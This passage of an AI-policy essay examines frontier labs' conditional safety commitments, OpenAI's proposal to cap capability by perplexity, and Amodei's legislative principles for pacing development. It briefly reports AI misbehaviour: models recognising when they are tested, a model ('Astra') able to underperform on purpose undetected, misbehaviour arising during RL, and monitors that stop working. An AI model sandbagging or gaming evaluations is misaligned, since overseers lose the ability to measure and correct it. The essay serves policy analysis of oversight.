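OpenAI would find it hard to use the exception after a failure of oversight. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards (OpenAI). A company that doesn't know this can't rigorously confirm that a rival has weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause keeps the stricter requirement in force when this information is missing, whereas Appendix A of Anthropic's policy lets the company continue. The condition about overall risk is also hard to meet. In the example with two developers, a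 second model with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe raises the total from 5 to 9.75 percent, however careless the first developer is.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival gives weaker protection. Suppose three companies' filters block 99, 95 and 70 percent of requests for help with weapons. If the two stricter companies both had a clause like OpenAI's, each could argue for a filter that blocked 75 percent. They would still be more careful than the third company, but its filter would determine how far they could lower their own.

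In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other relevant organisations adopt similar ones. It did not specify which organisations count, how many would have to adopt similar protocols, or whether it would tell the public before departing from the framework.

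If a company's promise has a specific exception, outsiders know what the company will do unless that exception occurs. Google DeepMind's wording is looser, because it lets the company cite any rival's behaviour as a reason not to begin. The company has good grounds for this in some cases, since protecting a model from theft achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But that reasoning, like Anthropic's marginal-risk argument, doesn't extend to a model that the company's own staff can't supervise.

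### Pachocki's proposal to measure intelligence by prediction

Any shared limit needs a measurement that every company can make. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as that measurement in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

To measure it, a developer gives a model text that it kept out of the training data and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The usual score is the logarithm of perplexity:

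> Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their product is 0.1, and the score is −ln(0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.77. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0.

OpenAI published its models' scores since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal codebase. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability a model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

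| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative ability in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities that he can't predict |

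Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. As the next abilities appear, he expects the main methods of alignment auditing to decline further and models to recognise more often when they are being tested or trained.

His main worry is that AI will start to improve pretraining. OpenAI's models went quickly from little success on open mathematical problems to a stream of results, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. AI would also help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up. He attributes most of OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 to earlier investments in research and computing, and only a small part to automation.

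Pachocki therefore proposes that before anyone uses models in the next range of scores, developers should agree on how to test them and how to probe their safety cases for weaknesses. Developers should also commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

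Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger that he doesn't spell out. Companies can measure it during pretraining, so they can see a limit approaching and stop before they reach it. Most tests of dangerous capabilities come after the model exists. A base model that has only learned to predict text also probably has little opportunity to underperform on purpose, whereas Astra can do so undetected when told to.

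### Problems with the yardstick

Perplexity doesn't measure everything that makes a model more capable. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. thezvi points out that on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The gains in between came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2, although the two models are very different to use and supervise.

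A developer approaching a binding limit could stop pretraining just short of it and use the computing power for RL, the stage in which much of the misbehaviour OpenAI reported in 2026 arose. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal therefore matter as much as perplexity, but he doesn't name them.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company may split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well and the negative logarithms total 200 for each, a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.8, and one that splits it into 200 scores 1.0. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested instead measuring the information needed per byte of text, which would be the same for both models here.

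Companies would still need shared test data. If every developer had the data, one of them could train on it, deliberately or not, and get a score that overstated its model's ability. A company trying to stay under a limit might instead leave similar text out of its training data to make its model look weaker. An outside body could keep the test data secret and run the measurements itself, but it would need access to each company's unreleased models.

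The unknown floor is a harder problem. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of 0, and nobody knows how low a score can go. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence. Limits would then have to be closer together just when measurement errors mattered most. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The researcher Toby Ord has questioned whether the shape of OpenAI's graph reflects real progress.

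Some people who study AI progress still welcomed the proposal. Cotra called perplexity a natural quantity to track and limit. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power would miss those efficiency gains, while a perplexity score would reflect them to the extent that they improved pretraining.

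Pachocki recognised that publishing the scores would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing competitors' positions makes a race more dangerous. That knowledge becomes useful once companies agree on a limit, because each can then see how close the others are to it. By early December, Microsoft was the only other company known to have published a comparable score. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capabilities but has not proposed a specific measure. It may also have legal reasons to wait, because its quiet period, the time after a listing when companies restrict what they publish, lasts until 14 December.

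### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned Pachocki's idea into two principles. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

Altman and Brockman's reason for limiting intelligence itself is unusual for an AI company. They write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, alignment alone would not be enough to lift a limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve or people's own capabilities grow, but they don't explain how to measure human capabilities or compare them with a perplexity score.

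Monitorability would be the main criterion for passing the first threshold, so the proposal deals directly with failing oversight. If every leading developer accepted it, a company whose monitors stopped working would have to stay below the threshold, and so would its rivals. But each company would need to meet the criterion for its own models. Otherwise, once one developer had good monitors, developers without them could pass the threshold too.

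Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's post sets no first limit, names nobody to check compliance and includes no penalty for breaking the rules. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. They also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. Like Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible, this commitment states priorities but includes no test for when it would take effect.

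PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds an objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. The objection matters if the score is treated as evidence of safety, but Pachocki proposes using it to decide when to demand such evidence.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on the same day as the OpenAI post. He wants legislation that has five elements and applies only to companies at or near the frontier. The table draws on accounts in Mynavi News and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

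| Principle | What the law would require | What it could do if oversight fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Reveal the decline before staff depend on the model |
| Testing and audits | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | Let someone outside the company stop the model |
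| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banking | Show whether monitors work as well as the company claims |
| Limit on self-improvement | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work, and an agency can extend the wait | Give people time to study the model |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and can block models that pass them without matching safety improvements | Hold back more capable models until oversight catches up |

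The most important change for oversight is the agency's power to block a company's internal use of a model, even one that nobody outside the company has used. Existing laws mostly leave that decision to the company. Extending the waiting period could also work as a fallback clause if the law tied the extension to test results. Otherwise, the period could end while reviewers were still unable to judge the model's work.

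A wait that applies to everyone also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting. If one company leads another by 60 days and waits 75 days alone, it falls 15 days behind, assuming the wait delays it day for day. If both wait 75 days, the first company keeps its lead.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but leaves the thresholds' values to a qualified agency. Such thresholds could be hard to apply. METR's staff and Anthropic's could not agree with confidence on whether Anthropic had crossed its own automated R&D threshold, and a regulator would probably have less information than either.

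He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they followed the rules. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts the principles on risk assessment and testing. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Anthropic already keeps its legal compliance document separate from its main safety policy. Testing also needs someone with the authority and the will to act on a bad result.

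Anthropic's lobbying gives some reason for caution about how far it will support these powers. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. A finding that monitors no longer worked would probably not have met that test, because it would show that a company couldn't detect danger, not that disaster was imminent. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead said soon afterwards that the company would change the language on state laws. Amodei's essay is much more demanding, but it names no bill or sponsor.

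### Who would have to agree

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It accepted that the leading labs would all need to take part, according to Scientific American. Inspectors could count missiles under those agreements, but a training run is harder to see from outside. A perplexity score is available to outsiders only if the company measures it and reports it honestly.

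Companies may not be free to make such agreements on their own. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He presumably meant competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A law imposing the same limit on every company would avoid that problem.

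Support among developers is uneven. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed Amodei's September proposal. Yet Google has continued to release frontier models rapidly, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

Smaller companies have a different objection. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules to suit themselves, since they can afford the lawyers. Limiting the law to frontier developers protects most start-ups from its costs, but a company trying to reach the frontier would have to pay them before it had a leading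 developer's revenue. His point about officials is harder to answer, because someone with the power to block a model could use that power to punish a company or favour its competitor. The law would therefore need published criteria and a way to appeal.

Governments are the larger obstacle. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese critics called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to preserve American dominance. That objection is easy to raise because Amodei combined cooperation on safety with strict controls on the chips China can buy, both in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and again in November. The American and Chinese governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help them respond to an accident but doesn't limit what either country's companies can build.

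American developers could still adopt a shared wait without China if their lead is as long as Amodei believes. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total. If Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months, and a 12-month lead to about eight.
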